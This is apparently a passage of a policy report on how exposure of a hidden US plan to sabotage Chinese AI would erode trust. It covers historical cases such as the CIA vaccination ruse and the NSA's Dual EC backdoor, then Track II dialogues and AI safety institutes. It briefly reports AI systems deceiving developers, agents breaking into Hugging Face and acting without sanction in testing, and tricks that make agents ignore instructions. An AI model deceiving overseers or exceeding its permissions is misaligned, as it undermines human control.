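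The study measures a gap between districts, so it can't show how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. It also leaves out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the conflict was worst. It can't cleanly separate the effect of the CIA's vaccination drive from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda about it, though some of the evidence points to the propaganda. In the districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination looked much the same before and after July 2011. The declines were larger where fewer people used or trusted mainstream media, even though those media had covered the story well. The survey of media habits dates from 2013, so the scandal may have changed the answers. Still, the news seems to have done the most harm when people heard it from someone with a reason to exploit it.

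American public health experts also objected to the drive. *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign* (Summers and Morrison) recounts that the deans of a dozen public health schools wrote to President Obama in January 2013. One of those schools, Columbia's Mailman School of Public Health, later made the case against the ruse in *White House Pledges End to Phony Vaccination Programs*: since the story broke, health workers had been murdered, authorities had suspended vaccination efforts, and polio had increased. The CIA (2014) replied that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the raid on bin Laden. This fairly answers anyone who blames the agency for all the killings, but it does not explain why parents in some districts stopped vaccinating their children in 2011.

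In August 2013 the CIA's director, John Brennan, adopted a policy against using vaccination programmes or their workers for operations, or seeking DNA through them. The White House told the deans about it in May 2014. A spokesperson said the agency was publicising the policy to deprive militants of an excuse for attacks. The policy was unlikely to have had that effect in the nine months before the deans learned of it.

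Vaccination had already begun to recover by then. The effect was weaker for children born after mid-2012, around when vaccination teams started to involve religious leaders and carry religious books and videos endorsing vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggested that this may explain the recovery, but did not test it.

The health workers' closest equivalents in AI are the experts and officials who argue for safety without knowing about anybody's secret plan. The Taliban's equivalents would be people in the rival country who already believed the safety arguments were a pretext and wanted others to believe it too. Parents in rural Pakistan had to rely on a preacher or a neighbour to tell them what the CIA had done, while Chinese officials would probably have the documents and analysts to read them. They might be better at distinguishing the planners from everyone else, but they would also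 understand exactly how serious the plan was.

### A back door in an encryption standard

An AI inspectorate would need technical standards as well as inspectors, and one party could secretly weaken those standards, as the NSA did with a standard used in encryption. Computers use random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. In the early 2000s the NSA promoted a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC.

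*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the Dual EC random number generator became a standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved a draft on random numbers from a subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO adopted a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for US government computers, did the same in 2006.

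Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number, s, which it multiplies by Q to produce its random output and by P to produce its next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to d times Q and kept d. That person can multiply an output, which is s times Q, by d to get s times P, which gives the generator's next secret number. With that number they can predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The real version trims the output slightly, so the attacker also has to do some guessing. An honest designer could have chosen the points so that nobody knew d.

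In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing Q and did not allow him to discuss that publicly. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, told a cryptography conference that Dual EC might contain a back door. NIST kept the method in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

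In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. NIST removed Dual EC from its recommendations in 2014.

Cryptographers had known since 2007 that Dual EC could contain a back door. Most of them thought nobody used it, but dozens of commercial products still included it in 2013, and NIST withdrew it only after the leak. This bears on the argument that a rival would learn little from the exposure of an AI plan if it already knew what the technology could do. NIST had known for six years that a back door was possible, but it changed its position only when there was evidence that somebody had put one there on purpose.

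The scandal also damaged NIST, which had not designed the method. Route Fifty (2014), a publication for state and local officials, judged that the worst harm was to organisations' confidence in NIST's future work, and reported calls for a critical review of other standards it had developed with the NSA. But NIST shared some of the blame. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that one of its outside reviewers, the computer scientist Ed Felten, found that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". Felten blamed this partly on a shortage of staff and of experience with the mathematics. Kelsey had written in an early draft that he had reached the limit of his competence, and asked for help from "the NSA guys". NIST's (2014) summary of the advisers' recommendations included more openness, more in-house experts and a clearer relationship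 with the NSA.

### Simon and Speck

Meanwhile, the NSA was promoting Simon and Speck, two ciphers it published in 2013 for scrambling data on small devices with little computing power. In 2014 the United States proposed them to ISO, where they went to the same subcommittee that had accepted Dual EC.

This time the delegates were much harder to persuade. For *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, Menn (2017) interviewed a dozen current and former delegates and read some of their emails. Several said Dual EC was a large part of the reason for their scepticism. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told him, "I don't trust the designers." Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked how companies and citizens could rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO's standards only a few years earlier. Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly to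 the United States, were among the opponents.

The NSA lost by small margins. In the first vote by country, 15 countries approved the ciphers and 8 opposed them, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. At a meeting in New Zealand in 2017, the Americans handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the weaker versions. The next vote passed, 15 to 7, but the one after that failed, 14 to 8. In April 2018 the working group voted to cancel the project, with 8 countries in favour, 4 against and 4 abstaining.

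With numbers like these, distrust among a few delegations that would otherwise have abstained or agreed was enough to defeat the proposal. International agreements on AI would be even easier to defeat, since a treaty between two countries fails if either one refuses.

The refusal had other causes besides Dual EC, and a designer with a spotless reputation might also have lost the vote. The opponents complained that the NSA would not explain how it had chosen the number of times each cipher scrambles the data, and that the explanation it finally gave relied on other people's research. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, a set of slides by two of the opponents (Ashur and Luykx, 2018), puts this secrecy first among their reasons. Delegates also doubted that anybody needed the ciphers. Curtis Dukes, who had run the NSA's defensive division, said there were probably legitimate questions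 about that.

Still, a committee demands less explanation from those it trusts. In 2003 the subcommittee set aside its own advanced draft for an American one that contained a hidden trapdoor. After 2013 it would not accept two ciphers that nobody had broken. Delegates who opposed the ciphers recalled an NSA official saying that the agency had apologised for Dual EC and that it was time to move on. They remained opposed, roughly as the worked example of a leaked AI plan would predict, because an agency hiding another back door would have apologised too.

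One British delegate, Chris Mitchell, supported the ciphers Simon and Speck even though he told Menn that trust in American government participants was "non-existent". He could support them without that trust because anyone can try to break a published cipher. Others had tried to break these two and failed, which was enough evidence for him.

The refusal was also incomplete. In November 2018, seven months after the cancellation, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee was responsible for these standards, not the one whose own standard the NSA had corrupted. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard again in April 2024.

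Of the three cases, this one bears most directly on the claim that exposure would weaken later proposals on AI. If the United States offered sensors for Chinese data centres after someone had exposed its plan to disable them, Chinese engineers would probably behave like the German and Israeli cryptographers, but with more at stake. They would ask why the designers had made each choice, and take a refusal to answer as a bad sign. But the cryptographers lost very little by saying no, because they already had other ciphers that did the same job. A government that turned down the sensors might lose the whole agreement, and with it any view of what the Americans were building.

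### How far distrust spread and how long it lasted

| | UN inspections | Vaccination drive | Dual EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did distrust reach people who were not involved?** | Officials feared damage to other UN disarmament work | Yes, ordinary vaccinators and doctors | Yes, NIST staff and the NSA's later designers |
| **Did it reach later proposals?** | Yes, the next inspectors had stricter rules but equal access | Yes, later vaccination drives in some districts | Yes, one ISO subcommittee refused, another accepted |
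| **How long did it last?** | Unclear, since Iraq had other reasons to refuse | Weaker after about a year | At least four and a half years |

The evidence that distrust spreads is strongest for Pakistan, where Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann could compare people who were more and less exposed to the propaganda. For UNSCOM, the evidence is mainly warnings from UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Ekeus and Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, that charges of spying could make future arms control agreements harder to verify. All three spoke within weeks of the reports, too early to know whether that would happen.

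Distrust spread unevenly, reaching people who looked as if they might be part of the same operation. Pakistani parents could not tell other honest vaccinators from Afridi's, who were honest too and did not know whom they were working for. Cryptographers had specific reasons to doubt NIST because they could see that it had ignored warnings, but they went on trusting one another. An AI expert who had never worked with the planners would have some protection from distrust if the rival could verify that, but very little if the planners had recruited unwitting experts as cover.

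The differences in how long the distrust lasted are harder to interpret. Every year, parents of newborns decide afresh whether to vaccinate, with new information and often with a health worker at the door. The ISO cryptography delegates were largely the same few dozen specialists, who met every six months and had long memories. Officials who negotiate on AI are more like the delegates, although a change of government can replace them quickly, which does not happen to cryptographers.

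All of these audiences had suspicions before the exposure. Iraq was accusing the inspectors of spying, the Taliban were spreading rumours about vaccines, and cryptographers had been warning about Dual EC for six years. The news changed behaviour much less where people had been less suspicious, as in the Pakistani districts with little support for Islamist parties. This fits the worked example, in which a doubter who began with very high trust kept the agreement after the leak. It is less encouraging for the United States and China, where few officials begin with that much trust in the other side.

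People remember these three scandals because they went badly. Intelligence agencies have surely used other respectable programmes as cover, and some of those must have been exposed without much consequence, so the three probably exaggerate the usual damage. They could also understate the damage from an AI plan. The CIA wanted one man's address and the NSA wanted to read messages. Neither was trying to leave a rival great power permanently unable to compete, and no government had to decide whether its survival depended on believing the next American proposal.

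## How vulnerable are Track II dialogues to hidden agendas?

The scientists, scholars and former officials in Track II dialogues meet their foreign counterparts for years, but like Pakistan's honest vaccinators, they cannot know everything their own side is planning. If a unilateral AI plan came to light, people in the rival country would ask whether the dialogues had been part of it.

### What the talks produce

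R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, both former US officials, take part in a long-running dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that such talks let experts explore where US and Chinese policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". If an idea is poorly received, officials can say that the professor who raised it was speaking personally. Officials also rely on outsiders for some of their thinking because they are too busy to hold 100-hour discussions or write 50-page studies.

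The talks also help each side learn what the other means by its terms. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has attended some of these exchanges, describes how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warned that "controllable" AI may mean either AI that protects its users or technology that foreigners cannot threaten. An agreement is of little use if the parties define its terms differently.

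Personal contacts are the third product, and they can outlast quarrels that stop official talks. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended its climate talks with the United States and several military and law enforcement dialogues. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, Kimmel recalls, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue survived both episodes, but its participants had caused neither, so its survival shows little about how it would cope with a scandal involving one of them.

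### The main dialogues

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue in 2019. Hass called its progress "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot. Xiao Qian, the CISS deputy director who has argued for working with Americans on AI safety, described the work with Edelman at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

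The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public. Four eminent computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, started them in October 2023. As Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) recounts, the scientists have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. They usually end by signing a statement:

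- **Beijing, 2024:** Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, or deceive its makers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a later proposal that developers prove to their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines.
- **Venice, 2024:** States should prepare for AI emergencies and pay for research on independent verification, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).
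- **Shanghai, 2025:** Governments and researchers should keep advanced AI aligned and under human control. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the signatories cited evidence of AI systems deceiving their developers.
- **London, 2026:** States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories expected that within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of a state.

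According to Kimmel, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. There are also Track 1.5 talks, which include officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met the Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing on 25 August to discuss AI and trade. A government can probably stop these talks more easily than Track II dialogues, because it can order its own officials not to attend.

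### Do governments listen?

If these dialogues have no influence on governments, losing them would not cost much. The evidence that they do have influence is circumstantial.

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credited the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but gave no evidence. A participant in the Biden administration's efforts gave a different account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. American officials pushed hard to get AI onto the leaders' agenda, and China at first gave them "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. Beijing changed its mind when it realised that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead and that talking carried little risk. Scholars may have made that change easier, but the account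 does not mention them.

The Geneva meeting reflected poorly on Track II. Hass described it as "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda, even though his dialogue with Tsinghua had already been running for about five years. Whatever its members had learned about each other's expectations either did not reach the negotiators or did not help them.

The channel for reporting AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, is a better candidate for Track II influence. The Noema essay had called for incident reporting. In May 2026 Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings, wanted the coming summit to establish official channels on AI risks and limited information-sharing about incidents. On 3 September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested the governments begin with emergency contact points in the relevant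 agencies. Less than three weeks later, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that officials had proposed a notification system for incidents threatening national security.

The experts suggested a hotline before officials did, but this doesn't prove that officials were following their advice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, officials could see for themselves that a hotline might be useful. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, thought in September that bigger steps, such as a joint working group, "might also need some accident or crisis".

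Experts do have access to officials. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other experts that July. Such a meeting shows that a senior politician considers the scientists worth meeting, though perhaps only for publicity.

The influence of Track II dialogues is hard to trace, partly because governments can take credit for good ideas that came from the talks, just as they can disown bad ones. The lack of proof of influence is therefore only weak evidence that the talks do nothing.

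### Why exposure would hurt the participants

Track II participants can't sign a treaty or give orders. The other side listens to them because it thinks they are candid, and their own government tolerates them because it thinks they are loyal. Keeping both reputations is hard even in good times, because speaking frankly to the other side can look disloyal to their own government. If a hidden unilateral AI plan were exposed, participants could lose both.

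Suppose an American AI company was secretly planning to disable Chinese projects, and one of its safety researchers had attended a Track II dialogue for years. The researcher might have asked how Chinese laboratories notice faults in their models, who has the authority to shut a model down, and how long that takes. These are sensible safety questions, but a saboteur would ask them too. If the plan came to light, Chinese participants rereading their notes would find many reasons to worry, and American investigators would want to know whether the researcher had told the Chinese anything about the plan.

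The public statements would make matters worse. If a planner had signed an IDAIS declaration, anyone could see the planner's name next to those of Yao, Zhang and other Chinese scientists.

Chinese participants would probably face the greatest personal danger. China's counter-espionage law, which its legislature widened in 2023, covers passing on documents and data related to national security, a category broad enough to worry anyone who discusses AI with foreigners. Xiao wrote that experts need to be able to disagree openly without fearing political or regulatory trouble for themselves and their employers, or difficulty travelling later. She wrote this when no plan had been exposed. If one were, a Chinese scholar might have to explain years of emails and dinners to the security services. Xiao recommended meeting online or in third countries, which would make frank conversation easier but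 would not protect a participant who has to go home afterwards.

### Those who knew and those who were used

Anyone judging the participants fairly would treat those who knew about the plan, and so deceived the other side, very differently from those who did not. Participants who did not know may still have helped the planners, as Shakil Afridi's nurses unknowingly helped the CIA.

The literary magazine *Encounter* belonged to a network of cultural organisations that the CIA secretly funded during the Cold War. One of its editors, the poet Stephen Spender, resigned in 1967 after the funding became public and said that others had misled him. His fellow editor Melvin Lasky had known about the money for several years. Readers could not have told from the magazine which editor knew.

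Chinese investigators would have a similar problem with an AI dialogue. Statements from the meetings would not help much, because an honest participant and a planner could both have spoken sincerely about the danger of extinction. The investigators would need to know who had seen the planning documents, whether the planners received reports of the meetings, and whether a participant had asked for details that only the planners could use. Americans would hold most of that evidence. An innocent participant would want the US government to publish it, but the government might have good reasons to refuse.

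Proof that an American participant did not know about the plan would not fully restore trust. Former American officials are useful to their Chinese colleagues partly because they know how officials in Washington think. If one of them had spent years sincerely assuring the Chinese side that nobody in Washington wanted to shut down Chinese AI, that person would have been badly informed, and the Chinese side would have no reason to rely on the next assurance.

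If a hidden plan were exposed, proposals from the dialogue would keep more of their value than assurances. An emergency contact point is equally useful whoever thought of it, and officials can judge the idea on its merits, as the British delegate Chris Mitchell did with the NSA's ciphers. Shared definitions would also still exist in writing, although officials might distrust any terms that the planners had used as cover.

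### Spies at the table

American officials allege that China sends spies to Track II talks, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The article gives this as a reason for their scepticism about such talks, which China wants more of. It names no official, spy or meeting, so it provides very little evidence that China has done this, though it is evidence that some Americans suspect it.

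An alleged spy might be an intelligence officer pretending to be a scholar, or a genuine scholar who writes a report for the Ministry of State Security afterwards. The second kind must be common, and Americans do something similar, since part of the purpose of Track II is to tell governments what the other side thinks. The line between the two is especially vague at institutions such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which Western analysts have long connected with that ministry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington nevertheless held talks on cybersecurity with CICIR for years.

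Americans have also been fairly open about what they hope to learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former US officials saw the official AI talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese counter-intelligence officer could quote that as proof that Americans treat dialogue as espionage.

Track II dialogues can survive the suspicion that participants report to their governments, because people prepare for it. They leave their laptops at home and avoid saying anything they would mind the other government knowing. These precautions are not enough if one side plans to disable the other's AI. Participants can keep quiet about secrets, but they may not know which seemingly harmless remarks about a laboratory's procedures would help an attacker.

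### Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences show how much suspicion an unofficial dialogue can withstand. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including one from China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meetings have continued since.

Both superpowers distrusted the conferences. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a staff analysis that described them as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. The analysis was right that the Soviet participants were not free agents, because the Communist Party approved who attended and expected them to report back.

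Both governments also found the meetings useful. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960, and within two months both were working in President Kennedy's White House. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, used a French scientist he knew through Pugwash to help carry American messages to North Vietnam.

The conferences gave officials ideas as well as contacts. At a meeting in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested putting sealed automatic instruments in each other's countries to detect underground nuclear tests. Their governments took up the idea but could not agree on how many inspections they would still need, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. In 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued at a conference in India that defences against missiles would speed up the arms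 race. Soviet leaders still supported such defences in 1967, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. Historians disagree about how much Pugwash contributed.

Pugwash's history therefore suggests that participants can be useful without being independent of their governments. Everyone could assume that Soviet scientists reported to Moscow and allow for it. Discovering that colleagues had used the meetings to prepare an attack would have been much more damaging, but that never happened at Pugwash. An AI dialogue might also survive decades of ordinary suspicion, but Pugwash's history does not show what would happen after a proven betrayal.

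### Protecting the dialogues

Organisers could require participants to disclose who pays them and who else they work for. The organisers of Pugwash learned the value of this early. Everybody knew that the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had paid for the first meeting, so the organisers were able to look for money elsewhere when he became too outspoken in his sympathy for the Soviet Union.

Disclosure rules would not expose a participant who was hiding a plan, because that person would leave it out of their declaration. But the rules would help honest participants once the plan was discovered. If a dialogue had always published its funders and its members' employers, Chinese officials could see which members had no connection to the company behind the plan. A false declaration would also be evidence of intent to deceive.

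The way many dialogues protect their participants makes this harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a briefing for a dialogue that follows the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The rule lets a Chinese official's adviser admit that a government policy is failing. But after a scandal, the same adviser might want a record showing that they said nothing improper. A sealed record that both hosts kept would help, although some people would speak less freely, and a security service might demand to read it.

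Another protection is to have several independent dialogues, so that a scandal in one does not end them all. The twelve dialogues may not be very independent, because several involve Tsinghua University. CISS, which is the Chinese host of both the Brookings dialogue and the one with Europeans, is based there, as are Yao and Zhang of IDAIS. If the authorities told Tsinghua to stop talking to foreigners, several dialogues could end at once. The China-Europe dialogue would have the best chance of surviving an American plan if European governments and companies could show that they had no part in it.

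If both governments keep the official incident channel open, participants who can no longer talk to each other can still pass an urgent warning through officials. But they would lose the discussions in which experts work out what such a warning should contain.

### Which topics could survive?

Choosing safe topics is the protection that researchers have worked out in most detail. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for topics that experts could discuss without helping the other side build more dangerous AI or revealing how capable their own country's AI is. This is hard because some safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model safer and easier to steer, but an army would also like a model that is easy to steer. Guest and Williams therefore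 recommended topics such as testing models before release, deciding which AI risks need international agreements, and spotting when a system behaves abnormally.

The list of safe subjects protects against leaks during a discussion. It deliberately leaves out the risk that attending makes people easier to spy on. It also wasn't designed for a rival who is planning sabotage, and it would need changes if there were one. For example, how a model's owners spot abnormal behaviour would no longer be a safe subject, because knowing this could help a saboteur degrade the model without anyone noticing.

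In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed a similar rule for the official talks, which would cover cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. This would prevent many arguments, but it would also exclude the policies that lead Chinese officials to suspect that safety is a pretext. The talks could therefore go smoothly without reducing that suspicion.

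Kimmel's survey, published in September 2026, gives some idea of which topics experienced people consider realistic for a government dialogue. Seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety rated 12 possible topics. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how likely the talks were to make meaningful progress and how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

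Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the problems were more urgent. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

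Thirteen respondents are too few to support firm conclusions. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and their referrals, and everyone in the first group had worked for the American government, so the survey does not measure Chinese officials' views. People who consider such talks pointless are also unlikely to spend years in Track II, which might explain much of the optimism. Still, the former officials' doubts resemble the scepticism Hass said he had heard inside and outside government. Even a minor scandal could be enough to make officials who already expect little from dialogue give up on it.

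Kimmel did not ask how the topics would fare if one side discovered a plan to sabotage its AI. Talks about terrorists and biological weapons would probably fare best, because they require little trust and experts can discuss safeguards without describing their own data centres. The nuclear talks could also continue, since both sides would have even more reason to fear an accident.

Working together to fix open-source software would be much harder, although it was one of the two topics the former officials thought feasible. Both countries use the same programs, so both gain when someone repairs a flaw. But until people install the repair, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to break in. Chinese engineers who had read an American plan to disable their data centres would have good reason to stop telling Americans about the flaws they found.

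## What would safety institutes and wider international bodies lose?

Unlike most people in Track II dialogues, the staff of AI safety institutes test some of the newest AI models before release. Their findings could help someone prevent an accident or plan an attack. American and Chinese institutes have barely begun to work together, so if a unilateral AI plan were exposed, they would mostly lose the chance of future cooperation.

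### The network and its changing names

Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and nobody appears to have published a fourth.

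The joint tests were mainly practice in how to test. In the exercise on agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked the transcripts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats the scores as less important than the methodological problems the testers ran into. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the language exercise, has chapters on Mandarin and Cantonese but lists no participant from China.

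The British and American AI safety institutes and their international network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Under President Biden, the American institute had worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government).

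The American centre's stated mission has changed too. In February 2026 its parent body, NIST (2026), wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but the statement would look bad if Chinese newspapers quoted it soon after a scandal.

The network is still active. UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. The American centre is doing much worse. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research,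 so neglect has already caused some of the damage that a scandal might cause.

### China's counterpart

The founders of the network left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, as a way for China to join the international discussion. The Carnegie Endowment calls it China's self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name translates more closely as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development before safety and does not include the word "institute".

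AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged that the association had brought together leading experts but faced obstacles to gaining the influence it sought. An agreement with it might therefore not bind a Chinese ministry, just as one with CAISI would not bind the Pentagon.

Contact between the two sides seems to happen mostly at conferences. CnAISDA had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening there on testing, standards and cooperation in frontier AI safety (Tsinghua AIIG, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which also runs the Track II dialogue with Brookings, was a co-host. If Beijing stopped that centre's foreign contacts after a scandal, the institutes' contacts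 could weaken as well.

China is still not a member of the network. If an American plan were exposed, it would be harder for Chinese experts to argue for joining and for existing members to invite China.

### What the institutes know

Most of what institutes share about test methods is harmless. The network's guide explains how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep logs, and get a model to perform as well as it can. The advice on performance could help a developer outrun its competitors, but the guide is public, so they can use it too. Canada's institute has argued for openness about the purpose and method of a test and for "selective disclosure" of the rest. It would hold back data on weapons and cyberattacks, and the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. A saboteur would want those tricks because, if a rival's data centre used AI agents to run its computers, someone who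 could make the agents ignore their instructions might not need to break in.

Test results would help with timing, because anyone planning to use an AI lead to stop everyone else needs to know how big the lead is and how long it will last. Governments use testing to assess this even without such a plan. In May 2026, NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its agreements with AI companies gave the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

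Access to unreleased models is the most sensitive item. The May announcement covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is sensible, because testers need to know what a model could do for a criminal who got round its safeguards. But a saboteur could also use a model with no safeguards against hacking. Exposure of the plan could end exchanges of models between allies, if the British government began to wonder what else the Americans were doing with them. It would not end an exchange between Washington and Beijing, because neither is likely to offer the other such access.

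Incident reports are harder to classify. A good one explains what went wrong, how the owner noticed and how long that took. A saboteur could learn from it how long an intrusion is likely to go unseen, or how to make an attack look like a malfunction already on record. But governments need these reports most when they distrust each other, because without them they may mistake an accident for an attack. The institutes have accidents too. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), in its account of the summer's AI incidents, links to a report by the British institute on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cyber testing. After the unilateral plan was exposed, governments would probably keep sending each other short warnings but leave out the technical explanation that would let the other side judge whether the incident was an accident.

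### An institute as an apparent accomplice

Suppose an American company secretly plans to disable Chinese AI projects and has trained a model that is very good at hacking. Before release, the company gives the American centre a version without safeguards, and its staff measure how well the model breaks into computer networks. Evaluators from other parts of the government may join, the testing can take place on classified premises, and a taskforce of national security experts gives feedback. NIST described these arrangements publicly in May, and they are reasonable ways to find out whether a model threatens Americans.

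If Beijing then discovered the plan, the same test would look like a weapons trial to a Chinese officer. The institute's staff might be innocent, because the company had no reason to tell them what it intended, and testing what a model can do does not show what its owner wants. Safety institutes depend on models lent by companies, much as UNSCOM depended on inspectors lent by governments, and they are no better able than UNSCOM was to check the lender's motives.

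The American centre would find it hard to prove its innocence. It would have to keep its classified records secret, and it no longer publishes the research that might have shown what it was doing. The White House has not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. American critics worry that this arrangement could lead the centre to soften its findings to please the industry. A Chinese analyst would be more interested in what the arrangement implied about the president's knowledge of the plan.

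People also move between the institute and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the institute under Biden, later joined Anthropic. Her move was ordinary, and companies benefit from hiring people who understand testing, but it would give investigators another link to explain.

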